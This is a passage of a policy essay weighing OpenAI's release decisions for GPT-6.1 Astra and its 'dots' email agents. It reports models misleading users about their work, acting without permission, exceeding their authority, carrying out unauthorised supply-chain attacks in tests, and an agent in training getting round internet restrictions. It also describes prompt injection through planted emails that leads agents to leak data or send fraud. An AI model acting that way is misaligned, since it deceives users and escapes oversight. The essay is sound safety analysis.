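GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor and gave up less readily on hard tasks. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued without asking permission, and used outside tools when that could be risky. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that she described a trade-off between a model that persists with difficult work and one that stays within its limits.

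Altman said that dots had been "safety tested" and that GPT-6 Astra was the company's best model at following human directions. OpenAI's tests of dots found some moderately serious cases in which a dot exceeded its authority, but no severe breaches or exfiltration. How reassuring these results are depends on how many trials were run and how hard the testers tried.

Both decisions would make sense if the standard were that a new model mustn't be worse than the current one at staying within its limits and reporting honestly. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't meet that standard, and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. But the standard covers only the model, and a dot that works unattended across many apps can do more harm than the same model in a chat window. The model's earlier release therefore doesn't show that it was ready for dots.

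OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a broader standard, under which the company considers whether its protections together are enough for a model's capabilities and access. This standard explains why dishonesty mattered so much in GPT-6.1 Astra. Users can't supervise an agent that doesn't ask when it should, or correct its mistakes if it gives a false account of its work.

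By the same standard, OpenAI would have to show that the protections around dots are enough for a connected mailbox. The evidence about the model is mixed. GPT-6 Astra had fewer misaligned outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated workplaces. But the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target gets from someone else. These simulations didn't involve email, but they tested whether the model would exceed its authority.

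The two decisions also make commercial sense. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and still sell its predecessor, whereas delaying dots would have left more of a new market to Meta. Other decisions suggest that commercial interest isn't the whole explanation. Earlier that month, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and tool use for its most powerful models, which must have been expensive. The best evidence of a safety standard would be holding back a whole product that customers couldn't replace with an older one, as Meta did with Muse in April.

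Neither decision shows how much prompt injection OpenAI will accept. It trusts its other safeguards to make up for a model that strangers can sometimes deceive, although it didn't trust them to do so for a model that exceeded its authority unprompted. The difference may be how often each model fails. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly deceived users regularly, while planted attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 0.21% of attempts in OpenAI's tests. If OpenAI launched dots because that rate was low enough, it must have some idea of what rate would be too high. It could publish that limit, along with the measured rate for a dot connected to a mailbox.

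### Full release, a narrower product or waiting

The table compares three choices for a developer whose email agent attackers can still sometimes deceive.

| Choice | What the user gets | What a successful planted email can do | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release: the agent sends to anyone without asking | Help with whole conversations, even while she is away | Send her private data to the attacker, or fraud to other people in her name | How the agent behaves with all its powers, partly at the expense of users and strangers |
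| Narrower product: the agent reads and drafts, and software blocks every other way out | Summaries and drafts that she sends herself | Give her a false summary or a harmful draft | What people ask for, what strangers send, and what the agent would have sent |
| Waiting | Nothing from this developer, though she may use a rival's agent | Nothing through this product | What hired attackers and invented mailboxes can reveal |

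A narrower product provides many of the same benefits. Of the four tasks in Newton's trial, the email to the lawyer was only a draft, and the insurance form mostly needed research. With an agent that couldn't send, he would have had to approve the replies to the radio show and the bookkeeper, which might have taken a minute. This limit would matter more to someone who receives hundreds of routine enquiries a day and wants answers to go out overnight.

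Developers can also learn much of what they hope to learn from real use by releasing an agent that drafts messages but can't send them. If users agree to share the necessary records, the developer can count how often the agent drafts a message that follows a stranger's instructions. The developer can then estimate how often a fully autonomous version would have sent such a message, without anyone having received one. The estimate would be imperfect, because attackers may put less effort into attacking an agent that can't send.

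Whether automatic sending is worth the extra risk depends on how often it fails and how much each failure costs. For the user who checks 40 messages a day, letting the agent send them unread would save about 61 hours a year, worth $1,825 at $30 an hour. Suppose she would have caught every malicious message by checking. If one message in 1,000 were malicious, automatic sending would be worthwhile only if those messages cost her less than $125 each on average. At one in 100,000, the limit would be $12,500.

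Many people could sensibly choose automatic sending for routine mail at the lower rate, but few could at the higher rate. Users can't make this calculation without the developer's figures, and the calculation leaves out any losses to the people they write to.

OpenAI already sells a much narrower product to its most cautious customers. Lockdown Mode restricts connections to outside services and turns off Agent Mode. Check Point's discovery shows that a narrower product can have flaws too, but OpenAI could fix this one on its servers. OpenAI leaves the agent out of its strictest setting for highly sensitive information, but many ordinary mailboxes contain information just as sensitive.

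Waiting makes the most sense when the developer has something specific to repair or find out. Meta used its delay to work on Muse's security, and OpenAI is investigating what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. Waiting for a complete solution would deprive people of useful products and might never end.

Most of the developers' arguments for launching an agent would also support launching one that only drafts emails and leaves the user to send them. The developer could still launch without a perfect defence, learn from customers and compete with rivals. The absence of known disasters is also a better argument for a cautious product than for a more powerful one.

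Layers of defence can justify giving an agent a wider power, such as sending to new addresses, if tests show that they limit the harm from that power. The benefits can justify it if customers gain much more from automatic sending than from good drafts. The user's consent can justify it if she understands the danger and would bear most of the loss herself.

These conditions may be met for one customer and not for another. A freelancer could reasonably let an agent chase her unpaid invoices if software limited it to emailing existing clients from a fixed template. The case is much weaker for a doctor's receptionist, whose mailbox is full of patients' letters. Both might subscribe to dots, but the subscription alone doesn't establish which powers either customer's agent should have.
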